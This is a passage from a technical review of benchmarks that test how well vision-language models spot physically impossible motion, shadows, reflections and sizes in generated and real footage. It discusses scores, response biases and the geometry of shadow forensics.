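| Qwen3-VL 30B | 58.4 | 90.0 | 74.2 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 58.4 | 92.8 | 75.6 |

Nine of the eleven had at least as high a balanced accuracy here as on Impossible Videos, so they probably had not relied much on telling real clips from generated ones. (This is not certain, because the violations may simply be easier to see. A single small generator made 195 of the 250 implausible clips, and its style could give them away.)

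Wang and colleagues rank the models by F1 to correct for the bias, but their F1 treats "plausible" as the positive class. A model that always answered "plausible" would score 66.7%, compared with 50% for random guessing. MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored 68.0% even though it missed nine out of ten violations.

In one clip, a dolphin hangs above the sea at a constant height. MiniCPM-V and LLaVA-OneVision both mistook this for an ordinary leap, which is a far more common sight.

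### People and models on the same clips

None of these comparisons shows how well ordinary viewers do at the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 untrained people and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers used five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, to continue real videos from their first frames. Some of the videos were filmed from a third-person view and others with head-mounted cameras in kitchens. For this comparison, the researchers kept only generated clips with clear physical errors, so calling one realistic was a mistake. They mixed these with an equal number of real clips and never showed a viewer both the real and the generated clip from the same source.

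| | Outside view: *J* | Outside view: balanced accuracy | Kitchen, first-person: *J* | Kitchen, first-person: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | 0.249–0.371 | 62–69% | 0.484–0.618 | 74–81% |
| Best model | 0.191 | 60% | 0.098 | 55% |

(The ranges cover the different generators. The balanced accuracy follows from *J*, as it equals half of 1 + *J*.)

People were not especially good at judging the outside views, and the best model was only slightly worse than they were on the generator that fooled people most. The gap was much larger on the kitchen clips, where the best model was barely above chance. People saw the errors in those clips more easily, possibly because generators handle a moving head-mounted camera badly. Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag 74% of the flawed outside views and 90% of the flawed kitchen clips. More frames and longer reasoning helped little.

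The models' explanations were often wrong too. In one clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no reason and grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed the fault at the wrong moment and blamed a shadow that was not there.

Zhang and colleagues also had 90 people with science or engineering degrees examine the full collection of generated clips. They found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person clips. A judge who could see such errors would therefore find them a useful sign that a clip like these is generated. But the source videos were chosen because they show a clear physical process, and a generated clip of someone talking at a desk offers fewer chances for a visible mistake.

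### PhysVista and newer models

Most of the scores so far come from models that their developers have since replaced. They show how researchers discovered the default to "plausible", but they are out of date as estimates of what models can do now. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a mixture of real and generated video.

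In one task, a model rates the physical plausibility of a clip from 1 to 5. The 200 clips include generated ones that people had already rated, sampled evenly across the five scores, and real ones that automatically count as 5. Peng and colleagues report the rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of a model's ratings follows the order of the reference scores. It is 1 for the same order and around 0 for no relation. In another task, with 100 items, a model says which of two clips is more plausible. The table compares GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 with earlier models from the same companies on these and other tasks:

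| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating plausibility (rank correlation) | 0.333 | 0.614 | 0.448 | 0.570 |
| Picking the more plausible clip (%) | 51 | 54 | 38 | 57 |
| Putting shuffled frames in order (%) | 41.3 | 82.7 | 52.0 | 90.7 |
| Predicting what happens next (%) | 48.1 | 46.7 | 48.1 | 58.5 |
| Choosing the change that would remove a violation (%) | 71 | 88 | 82 | 87 |
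| Naming exactly the principles broken (%) | 14.7 | 20.5 | 12.1 | 15.6 |

Both newer models are much better at ordering frames, and their plausibility ratings are closer to people's. A model that cannot tell which frame came first is unlikely to judge motion well, so the gain in ordering removes one obstacle. However, GPT-6 Sol is no better than GPT-5.2 at predicting what happens next, and both newer models rarely identify exactly which principles a clip violates. They do far better when the question assumes a violation and offers possible corrections.

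The rank correlations need some caution, because the scale reflects both a clip's physics and whether the clip is real. Suppose that 40 of the 200 clips were real and the other 160 were spread evenly over the five scores. A judge that ignored physics and gave every real clip a 5 and every generated clip a 1 would have a rank correlation of about 0.57, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising generated footage.

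Results on pairs of clips support the same conclusion. Models were most accurate when one clip was real and the other generated, and much less accurate when both were generated and people had rated them only one or two levels apart.

The scores of 54% and 57% on the pairs appear to be above chance. Some pairs consist of two real clips, for which the right answer is that they are equally plausible, so a model appears to have three possible answers, which would put chance at about 33%. Peng and colleagues do not state a chance level. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, at 59%. With only 100 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test cannot show which of these three models is best.

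Models did badly on the pairs of real clips because they tended to name a winner anyway. This lowers the total score even for a model that ranks other pairs well. If a third of the pairs had two real clips and a model always named a winner, a total score of 54% would mean that it got 81% of the remaining pairs right. In practice, a user who asks which of two genuine videos looks less plausible may get a confident answer.

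The ratings have a similar problem. A model gives most clips the same rating, whatever they show, which Peng and colleagues call score collapse. Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi K2.5 gave the top score to a large share of both real and generated clips, so they were often right about real clips by default, as LLaVA-NeXT was on ImplausiBench. The rank correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 0.024.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 instead leaned towards the lowest score and did very badly on real clips, so models do not always default to "plausible". When Zhang and colleagues asked for one of two labels, Gemini 3.0 Pro called most flawed clips realistic. The form of the question may therefore affect which way a model leans, though the model version and the clips also differed. Peng and colleagues suspect that models favour certain score tokens, the pieces of text that stand for a 1 or a 5.

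Another task was to mark when a violation occurs. The score is the time that the marked and true intervals share, divided by the total time they cover. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54.9% and GPT-6 Sol 53.0%. For a two-second violation, that is like marking an interval of the right length about 0.6 seconds too early or too late. But Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.8%, even though its plausibility ratings had almost no relation to people's. These scores are weak evidence that the models found the violation, because a model can get a fair score on a short clip by marking most of the video.

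PhysVista has no human scores for these tasks. A careful viewer's ratings would not match the reference scores perfectly either, so a correlation of 0.61 could be close to human performance or well below it. On the available evidence, newer models are clearly better judges than those from a year earlier, but nobody has yet shown that they match people on generated video.

### Ranking generators and judging clips

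Developers of video generators already use vision-language models as judges. *Physis-Lang* (2026), which proposes rewriting captions to improve the physics of generated video, replaced an older automatic judge with GPT-5.5. The older judge had given nearly the same middling scores to generators of very different quality, whereas GPT-5.5's judgments matched people's in most cases.

A judge can be good enough to compare generators and still be unreliable on single clips. For example, a judge might flag 40% of flawed clips and 20% of clips without flaws. If 90% of one generator's clips are flawed and 50% of another's are, the judge will flag 38% of the first generator's clips and 30% of the second's. With 1,000 clips from each, it will almost certainly rank the two generators correctly, even though it misses 60% of the flawed clips.

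*RoboProbe* (November 2026), a study of generated robot videos, reports that its own purpose-built measure ranked five generators in the same order as human annotators did. It also reports that detecting physics violations directly with vision-language models is still challenging. Its test set has 761 generated videos with human labels and 130 real ones. If a judge misses a violation in a generated preview, a robot's planner may choose an action that cannot work.

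## Tests of shadows, lighting and reflections

A shadow that falls the wrong way is usually wrong in every frame that shows it, so researchers can use a single picture to test whether a model notices it. If the model fails, it cannot be because the software skipped the faulty frames. Shadows also follow an exact geometric rule, so an analyst can check them in a photograph with a ruler.

### The geometry of shadows

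A point in shadow, the point on the object that casts the shadow there, and the light source all lie on one straight line. A camera without lens distortion keeps straight lines straight, so in the picture, a line from a shadow point through the matching point on the object must pass through the spot where the light appears, or would appear if the picture extended far enough. With only one light source, all such lines meet at that spot, regardless of the light's distance or the shape of the ground.

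Take a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, with three upright posts in the sun. Positions count from the bottom left corner:

| | Base | Top | Tip of shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | (300, 250) | (300, 400) | (220, 200) |
| Post B | (600, 250) | (600, 400) | (640, 200) |
| Post C | (800, 250) | (800, 400) | (880, 200) |

The lines from the shadow tips through the tops of posts A and B are

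y = 200 + 2.5(x − 220) and y = 200 − 5(x − 640).

The first two lines meet at x = 500, y = 900, which puts the sun 300 pixels above the upper edge of the picture. Any two lines that aren't parallel meet somewhere, so the test is whether post C's line passes through the same point. That line, y = 200 − 2.5(x − 880), reaches a height of 900 at x = 600, so it misses the sun by 100 pixels. Post C's shadow therefore cannot come from the same light as the other two. Its tip should be at (920, 200), only 40 pixels from where it is.

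Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, gives a similar example with a car he pasted into a street scene. The lines from the street's shadows meet at one point, but the lines from the car's shadow miss it.

In most photographs it is hard to tell which part of an object cast which part of its shadow. In *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) therefore had the analyst mark a wedge, a range of directions that must contain the light, and used software to check whether all the wedges overlap. They also used the shading on curved surfaces, which gives a looser constraint. In their simulations, the median probability that a randomly placed light satisfied every constraint fell from 0.73 with one constraint to 0.10 with five and 0.01 with twenty. With 50 constraints, the method caught 80% of simulated composites whose two light sources were 10 degrees apart,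 and it raised no false alarms.

The method assumes one dominant light, so it suits sunny streets better than rooms with several lamps. A fake picture can also pass the test. Kee and colleagues slid a toy robot's shadow along its own lines in Photoshop, and the altered picture still passed.

Generated pictures used to fail tests of shadow consistency. In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) asked the image generator DALL-E 2 for three cubes on a sunny sidewalk, and in all 25 pictures the shadows were inconsistent with a single light. He warned that later generators might learn to make shadows consistent.

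People judge shadows badly by eye. In *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (Nightingale, Wade and colleagues, 2019), 102 people looked at rendered street scenes and judged whether one lamppost's shadow was consistent with the others. They judged 75% of the consistent scenes correctly but only 46% of the inconsistent ones. In an older experiment that the paper describes, people were almost perfect when shadows ran in opposite directions and close to chance when the error was subtle.

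### ShadowBench

ShadowBench, which Morita and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether vision-language models know which way a shadow should fall. It starts from pairs of real photographs, one of an empty place and one of the same place with an object in it. Where the ground is 60% as bright with the object there, the shadow has an opacity of 40%. This lets the researchers lift the object and its shadow off the background and put them back in three ways:

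- Correct: the object has its own shadow.
- Removed: the object has no shadow.
- Mirrored: the object and its shadow are flipped left to right together, while the background keeps its original lighting.

An automatic check and three human reviewers reduced 2,715 scenes to 458. In the first task, a model reads the direction of a visible shadow. In the second, it sees the picture without the shadow and infers where the shadow would fall, using clues such as other shadows and the sky. In the third, it judges whether a shadow is consistent with the scene, either from a single picture or by choosing between the correct and mirrored versions. The scores are balanced accuracies in per cent:

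| | Gemini-3.1-pro | GPT-5 | Gemma-4-31B | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, left or right | 92.4 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 50.0 |
| Reading, three directions | 88.6 | 81.7 | 86.8 | 93.2 | 33.3 |
| Reading, five directions | 74.8 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 84.7 | 20.0 |
| Inferring, three directions | 50.8 | 46.4 | 42.0 | 85.7 | 33.3 |
| Judging a single picture | 52.4 | 52.7 | 51.3 | 92.6 | 50.0 |
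| Choosing from a pair | 63.0 | 54.1 | 50.3 | 90.9 | 50.0 |

The better models can see shadows and say roughly where they point, but much less precisely than the geometric test requires. When Morita and colleagues asked for the direction as an hour on a clock face, the best model was exactly right 31% of the time. In the example above, post C's false shadow and its correct one both point to about four o'clock, so even an answer correct to the hour would not expose the error.

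Without the shadow, 14 of the 19 open models in the study each gave a single direction for at least 80% of the scenes. Gemma-4-26B, for example, answered "right" 84% of the time, although it had read visible shadows correctly in 86.6% of cases with the same three options.

On single pictures, every model scored close to 50%, but the models' biases ran in opposite directions. GPT-5 answered that the shadow was consistent 92% of the time, which, given its score, implies that it accepted about 95% of the correct shadows and 89% of the mirrored ones. Gemini-3.1-pro answered that the shadow was inconsistent 77% of the time, which implies that it rejected about 79% of the mirrored shadows and 75% of the correct ones. If a newsroom used them to check shadows, GPT-5 would approve almost everything and Gemini-3.1-pro would reject most genuine photographs.

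Gemini did better on the paired test, which gets around this habit. It chose the same picture in both orders for about 65% of the pairs, and it was correct in 70% of those. So it detects the direction of the shadow to some extent, though far less than people do.

Morita and colleagues describe Gemini as the only model above chance on this task, but their figures suggest that GPT-5 has a weak ability too. Although GPT-5 usually picked the same side when the two pictures were swapped, it got 79 pairs right in both orders and only about 41 wrong in both, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The open model Gemma-4-12B, at 56.0%, shows a similar pattern.

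Models did far better when the choice was between a correct shadow and no shadow at all. The open models averaged 80% on that test, compared with 51% when both pictures had a shadow. They seem to have learned that an object on the ground should cast a shadow, but not that its direction depends on the light. (They could also get some of these right by choosing the picture with more in it.)

Asking the models to reason step by step did not help, while letting them borrow a shadow from an image generator did.

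### Clues from mirroring and compositing

Morita and colleagues checked whether the editing itself affected the results. Reassembling the pictures had little effect on how well the open models read them, since they averaged 60.1% on the original photographs and 61.2% on the composites. Mirroring hardly changes a shadow that points almost straight towards the camera. This happened in 14 scenes, but leaving them out only raised Gemini's score on pairs from 63.0% to 63.4%.

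The flip reverses the object along with its shadow, so the object's shading still matches the shadow and only the background is inconsistent with them. Other side effects, such as backwards lettering, could reveal the false picture. Such clues cannot explain why models fail, but they could account for some of Gemini's success and some of people's.

To isolate the shadow, Morita and colleagues rotated it without changing the object. The open models' average rose to 64.0%, apparently because a rotated shadow no longer has a shape that the object could cast. On the 112 pairs that survived stricter screening, the models scored 57.1% and people 94.4%. The researchers then had an image editor redraw each rotated shadow on a blank background, so that the editor had no information about the scene's lighting. The models' accuracy fell closer to chance as the editing left fewer clues, averaging 52.3%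 on the 98 of 1,374 redrawn results that reviewers found free of visible flaws.

*ShadowBench*'s human scores come from three master's students, who each answered questions about 80 scenes per task. Its mirrored shadows were off by a median of 153 degrees, nearly the opposite direction, so the gap between people and models applies to blatant errors. Post C's shadow is off by about 9 degrees in the picture, and the results of Nightingale and colleagues suggest that many people would miss an error of that size.

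### Faults built by a new method

The benchmark of Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, tests whether a model can learn to spot such faults from examples. It contains 5,500 rendered pictures in 500 families, each with one clean picture and ten faulty ones. Five of the faults concern light on objects and the ground:

- a shadow in the wrong direction
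- a missing cast shadow
- a missing dark line where an object touches the ground
- a shadow that disagrees with the shading on the object
- a highlight in the wrong place

In three of the cases, a mirror reflection is missing, appears at the wrong angle or shows the wrong object. In one of the remaining two, an object floats, and in the other, a distant object covers a nearer one.

Esfahani and colleagues first tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, without extra training. It classified 97% of the faulty pictures as faulty, but also 98% of the clean ones. Its plain accuracy was 88.4% only because ten in every eleven pictures have a fault, and its balanced accuracy was 49.5%. On filmed and generated clips, the related LLaVA-NeXT had the opposite bias and classified nearly everything as plausible, so the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. Here the researchers prompted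 the model for a diagnosis, and ten of the eleven possible labels were faults, which may have biased it towards reporting one.

After fine-tuning (further training) on 3,300 of the pictures, LLaVA caught 99.6% of the faulty pictures in new scenes of the same kind, although it still flagged about 14% of the clean ones. One further test used new shapes, materials and lighting. Another kept the appearance similar but created each fault by a method not used in the training pictures. For example, a program can make a wrong shadow by moving the light or by copying in a shadow from another rendering, and the training pictures used only one of these methods.

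| | New scenes | New appearance | New way of building the fault | People, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean or faulty (macro-F1) | 94.8 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| Which fault, if any (macro-F1) | 64.0 | 52.4 | 40.8 | 82.0 |
| Correct explanation (%) | 77.4 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 91.0 |

(Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the labels, so the few clean pictures count as much as any one type of fault.)

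The drop from 64.0% to 40.8% suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise traces of the method a program used to build the faults, such as a faint edge around a copied shadow. If it had learned how shadows and mirrors work, the method should have made little difference. Esfahani and colleagues list a likely trace for every fault. For instance, removing the dark line under an object can leave a bright rim.

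The new faults may also be harder to see. The researchers matched them to the old ones in size and strength, but they report no human scores for them. A score for a model trained on the second method would also show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity. Still, 40.8% is far above chance for eleven labels, so some of what the model learned carried over.

*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tests more directly whether models rely on editing traces. The researchers cut out an object and pasted it back in the same place, which leaves traces but creates no inconsistency. Models did no better on these pictures than on untouched ones, so traces alone did not explain their scores on the real test. Unlike LLaVA, however, these models had not been trained on such pictures.

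In an early trial, the fine-tuned LLaVA showed the same weakness with shadow direction that ShadowBench found. It correctly named every missing cast shadow but only 12% of the shadows that pointed the wrong way. The labels partly explain the low score, because a shadow in the wrong direction also disagrees with the shading on the object, and the benchmark counts these as two different faults.

Esfahani and colleagues also tested the model on pictures from real image-editing systems, using questions that Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) wrote for *PICABench*. It answered 38.6% correctly, and 49.1% after training on similar edited pictures. The original questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, unless the scoring also required a correct explanation. Training on rendered faults did not produce a usable checker of edited photographs. Esfahani and colleagues say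 that a high violation score does not prove forgery and that their system is not "an authenticity oracle".

### Reflections

Reflections in a flat mirror follow almost the same rule as shadows. The lines that join points on an object to their mirror images are parallel in the real scene, and in a photograph they converge on one point, as railway tracks do. As with shadows, people seldom notice small errors. When Nightingale and colleagues moved the reflection of a street sign, people judged 50% of scenes correctly with an average error of 1 degree, 62% with 2.4 degrees and 73% with 3.5 degrees. (The camera angle also differed between the first of these experiments and the other two.)

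In *When Depth Lies*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the more basic question of whether models understand what a mirror shows. They collected 1,011 pictures of real scenes with mirrors, glass, water and other reflective surfaces, and wrote 14,140 questions about them. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 40.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, compared with 14.1% for chance. People scored 85.0% from the pictures alone and 90.7% when they also had the distance measurements given to the models.

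In one task, a model must decide whether an object appears directly, only in a reflection, or both. It gets credit only if it answers three linked questions about the object correctly. Gemini-3.8-Flash did this for 37.4% of objects, compared with 92.3% for people. The models were given the outline of each mirror, so they did not have to find it. In a separate comparison, providing the outline raised Qwen3.5-9B's overall score by only one point.

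None of these pictures contains a faked reflection, so the scores do not measure how often a model would catch one. But a model that cannot match an object to its reflection has no sound basis for judging that the two are inconsistent. It might also mistake a reflected person for a real one and judge a genuine photograph to be impossible.

### From stills to video

A model that cannot tell which of two shadows is correct in a sharp photograph is unlikely to do better with 16 video frames of the same view. To that extent, results on still images also apply to video. But still images do not test whether a model can judge events, such as a fall that takes too long or an object that vanishes behind a wall.

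Video also contains evidence about light that a still lacks. The sun moves by only about 0.04 degrees in ten seconds, so if the camera is fixed, lines drawn from shadows through the objects that cast them should meet at practically the same point in every frame. Someone walking across a square adds new lines in each frame. If their shadow slowly rotates while they walk straight ahead, the lighting is wrong even if each frame is consistent on its own. Tests on stills cannot show whether movement makes such errors easier for a model to notice, or whether the model misses them because it handles each frame separately.

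The tests also cover only some lighting conditions. ShadowBench leaves out soft shadows, which are common in footage from cloudy days, and scenes with several light sources, such as streets at night.

Researchers use models to judge light in generated video. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated worlds that users can explore, has a vision-language model compare later frames with the first one. The model scores each reflection from 0 to 2, and its instructions also require shadows to match the visible light sources. Comparing a frame with a reference may be easier than judging it alone, but Gemini-3.1-pro scored 63% on pairs, which is a reason to compare such scores with human ratings before relying on them.

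The wording of the question may also matter. Pu and colleagues write that broad questions such as "Is this edit correct?" often get vague or invented answers, so they mark the part of the picture where the evidence should be and ask several narrow questions about that part. This is practical for a benchmark, because people have already worked out where to look, but someone checking a stranger's clip would first have to find the suspicious shadow.

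## Tests of size and scale

A cat as big as a house is as impossible as a ball that halts in mid-air, but it can be harder to recognise because in a photograph it may look like an ordinary cat close to the camera.

Researchers have built far fewer direct tests of impossible size than of impossible motion. Most tests of size measure a related skill, estimating how large or how far away things are. A model could have either skill without the other, so its accuracy at estimating does not show whether it would detect that a cat towering over a street is impossible.

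### Why size is hard to judge

In a simple camera, the height of an object in the picture is

y = f × H / Z,

where *H* is the object's real height, *Z* is its distance and *f* depends on the lens. A toy bus 30 centimetres tall at 2 metres therefore covers as many pixels as a real bus 3 metres tall at 20 metres. To tell them apart, a viewer relies on other clues, such as the known size of a person or a door, the way parallel lines converge with distance, the place where an object touches the ground, and the speed at which things move.

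Contact with the ground is the most exact of these clues. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a level camera at height *C* above flat ground, a point on the ground at distance *Z* appears *f* × *C* / *Z* below the horizon, where *f* is the focal length of the lens. Dividing an object's height in the picture by the distance of its base below the horizon gives *H*/*C*, where *H* is the object's real height, because *f* and *Z* cancel out. If the camera was 1.6 metres up and a cat's height in the picture is twice the distance from its paws to the horizon, the cat is 3.2 metres tall.

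This works only if the cat really stands on the ground and the camera height is known. A one-tenth-scale model street filmed from 16 centimetres has the same proportions as a full-size street filmed from 1.6 metres. An object in the sky does not touch the ground. A hornet 4 centimetres long, flying at 1 metre per second a metre from the lens, looks as large and crosses the picture as fast as a 10-metre aircraft flying at 250 metres per second 250 metres away.

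Genuine photographs can also show sizes that look impossible, as when tourists pose so that they seem to hold up a distant tower.

### Falling as a clue to scale

Movement can reveal scale because gravity is just as strong in a model room as in a real one. A fall from rest takes t = √(2h/g), or about 0.51 seconds for a drop of 1.25 metres and 0.16 seconds for a drop of 12.5 centimetres. If someone films a 1:10 model of a room and plays the clip at normal speed, a ball that seems to drop 1.25 metres lands after 0.16 seconds. A viewer who thinks the room is real sees the ball fall in less than a third of the expected time, as if gravity were ten times as strong.

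Film crews can hide this by shooting the model at a high frame rate and slowing the playback. A 1:10 model needs a slowdown of √10, or about 3.2, so the crew would shoot at 76 frames per second for playback at 24. The fall then takes 0.51 seconds on the screen. In general,

apparent gravity = g × (assumed size / true size) / (slowdown)².

Ordinary slow motion has an effect too. At half speed, a genuine fall appears to happen under a quarter of normal gravity.

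The same two unknowns, scale and frame rate, complicate a finding about generated video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues' *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025), which predates Principia, compared falling balls in generated clips with the motion expected on Earth and found "systematic under-acceleration across all models". If a generated ball seems to drop 1.25 metres in 0.71 seconds, it appears to fall under about half of normal gravity. But the timing would be right if the ball and the room were twice as large as they look, or if the clip showed ordinary motion at 71% speed. Nobody filmed the scene, so it has no true size or shooting speed to check against. A viewer can only check whether the fall fits the objects' apparent size and the speed of everything else in the clip.

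Comparing two falls in one clip, as Principia does with paired objects, avoids much of this difficulty. If two balls falling side by side with negligible air resistance accelerate differently, no single choice of scale and frame rate can explain it. Thozhiyoor and colleagues write in the full title of the earlier paper that the models "Don't Know Galileo's Principle", usually stated as the rule that all objects fall with the same acceleration.

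Slow falls may soon stop being a useful sign of generated video. Thozhiyoor and colleagues added small trained components, called gravity adapters, to two versions of the video generator Wan. They report that the adapters corrected the fall of a single ball and made it more consistent across attempts.

At the usual one or two frames per second, a vision-language model could not time such falls anyway.

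### Estimating sizes

One task in PhysVista, which also tests judgements of plausibility, asks for the ratio between the sizes of two objects in a video. Human annotators supplied the answers as fractions, such as 1/3, and the models chose from a list. Peng and colleagues report these scores:

| | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.0 |
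| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.3 |

GPT-5.2 beat its successor, GPT-6 Sol, by five answers on this task, which has only 60 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol is worse at the task. However, GPT-6 Sol showed no sign here of the large gain it made on other tasks, such as recognising camera movements, where it scored 74.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 38.5%.

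Models did slightly better on the ratio task with generated videos than with real ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that generated scenes may be less cluttered, which would make the objects easier to compare. Their benchmark also asks whether one object could fit into another, which comes closer to testing impossible size, but they combine these questions with other spatial questions in a single score.

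Photographs give a larger sample. Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *SPATIALAB*, wrote 1,400 questions about cluttered real scenes, 252 of them about size and scale. Each has four options, so chance is 25%:

| | Size and scale (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 44.8 | 54.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.7 | 50.1 |
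| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.7 | 42.9 |

People scored 87.6% on the benchmark as a whole. All of these models beat chance on size and scale, but GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro surprisingly scored below a small open model. With 252 questions, the standard error is about 3 points, so that gap could be luck. But size and scale was the weakest of the six categories, which include navigation and orientation, for five of the seven commercial models, including these two. This suggests a real difficulty, either with size or with these particular questions.

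Multiple-choice options also raise scores. When Wasi and colleagues removed them from the benchmark, the best model scored 40.9% overall and people scored 64.9%. Even people often fail to produce the expected answer without options, so an answer marked wrong is not always a sign of poor vision.

### When size and distance conflict

A viewer has to know roughly how far away an object is to judge whether it is the wrong size. Min and colleagues tested what happens when apparent size gives the wrong impression of distance. They rendered two objects at fixed distances from the camera in a tunnel 2 metres wide and 2 metres high. They varied the objects' sizes in 11 steps, so that the farther object ranged from a third as large as the nearer one to three times as large. The models had to say which object was closer.

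The score is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer when the choices are "yes" and "no", so a model with no idea scores about 0.5:

| | Farther object smaller | Farther object larger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.507 | 0.515 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.609 | 0.553 |
| Molmo-7B after spatial training | 0.888 | 0.643 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.530 | 0.487 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B after spatial training | 0.895 | 0.689 |
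| RoboRefer-2B | 0.804 | 0.743 |

(The spatial training used about 2 million examples.)

Training made both models better at judging distance, even when size was misleading. Training helped much more when the larger object was also the nearer one, so the trained models seem to rely partly on the rule that large things are close. RoboRefer, which other researchers trained on more than 20 million examples using the same base model as NVILA, relied on this rule less. Qwen was guessing in both cases, so its equal scores don't show that it avoids the rule.

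Min and colleagues found that models similarly tend to judge objects higher in the picture to be farther away. This works for objects on level ground, but a lamp hanging near the camera also appears high up. In one set of four-option questions about indoor scenes, the large model Qwen3-VL-235B answered 73.3% correctly when the farther object was higher in the picture and 41.7% when it was lower.

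A model that treats "large" as "near" could mistake a giant cat for a normal-sized one close to the camera. Min and colleagues did not test this, since they did not ask whether any size was impossible. They also ran the size test only on small open models. In the version that varied position instead of size, GPT-5.2 answered 61.3% of the questions correctly by default and 95.3% when it reasoned first, so stronger models might also overcome a misleading size.

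### Noticing an impossible size

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, come closer to a direct test. Their benchmark, ContraSense, uses pictures of things that contradict common sense, such as a cat towering over city buildings. They compare five kinds of violation, and a picture can contain more than one. A language model wrote the captions and questions, an image generator made the pictures, and five people removed unclear cases.

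The models answered six questions about each picture, with five options each. The questions cover the objects' category, colour, number and position, whether an object is counterintuitive, and which description matches the strangest feature. The scores, in per cent, are:

| | Strange setting | Strange attribute | Wrong size | Impossible physics | Wrong function or state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
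| GPT-4.1 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 52.1 | 52.1 | 50.7 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.2 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 47.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.5 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 42.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 41.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 32.7 |

People scored 96.0% across all the pictures. Lin and colleagues write that size anomalies consistently lead to lower performance, especially in open models. Size was the hardest or second-hardest kind of anomaly for the four open models they tested, but the second or third easiest for the four closed models. GPT-4.1 did about as well on size as on strange settings. The results therefore don't show that impossible size is generally harder for models than impossible physics.

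The scores also don't show how often a model noticed the size. Lin and colleagues define the score by the worst of the six answers, so a model that recognised the giant cat but miscounted the buildings would fail. They may not have applied this definition strictly, because they call scores as low as these "near-random" for pictures with a wrong function or state. That would fit a single question with five options, where chance is 20%, but guessing would almost never get all six right.

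GPT-4.1 scored 86.1% on ordinary pictures. Its lower score on strange pictures may be partly due to a difference in the questions. For ordinary pictures, a question about function replaced the one about the strangest feature, and models shown only visual noise answered the function question correctly more than 95% of the time on average.

The newest model in the comparison is GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. The anomalies are also deliberately obvious. A model that scores well on anomalies like a cat taller than a house might still miss a doorway a third too tall for the people walking through it.

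In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) used subtler errors to test models as judges of generated images. The altered pictures include 73 with a scale distortion, in which an editing model changed an object's proportions but kept the lighting and perspective realistic. In one, a builder pours concrete from a "heavy metal bucket" that has shrunk to the size of a soup can.

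Such a bucket is unsuitable for the job, but it could exist. The models had to judge how well a picture matched its written prompt, and some prompts asked for impossible sizes, such as an astronaut no larger than a grain of rice exploring a vinyl record. A judge would be wrong to mark this picture down because astronauts are not that small. The test therefore measures whether a model compares sizes with the description, not whether it judges if those sizes are possible.

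Khan and colleagues group scale distortion with other visual errors, such as wrong colours and missing objects. Across all kinds of image error, when four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated one picture at a time, they gave 32 to 56% of the faulty pictures the same score as the originals. When they compared the faulty picture with the original, they failed to prefer the original in 18 to 36% of cases.

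A model's score can change even when the model has not found the error. With the simplest prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating changed for 54% of the faulty pictures and for 45% of those with a harmless edit, so much of the apparent detection could be ordinary variation in the ratings. In direct comparisons, the models also tended to pick a winner when the edit was harmless and both pictures deserved the same verdict.

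## What the models encode but fail to use

When a model calls an impossible clip plausible, the fault can lie at any of four points between the video file and the answer:

| Possible cause | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The frames miss the event | Denser sampling corrects the verdict, and people who see only the same frames also fail |
| The vision encoder does not represent the event | No classifier can separate possible from impossible clips using the encoder's output |
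| The language model does not use what the encoder supplies | A classifier succeeds on the encoder's output while the model's answers stay near chance |
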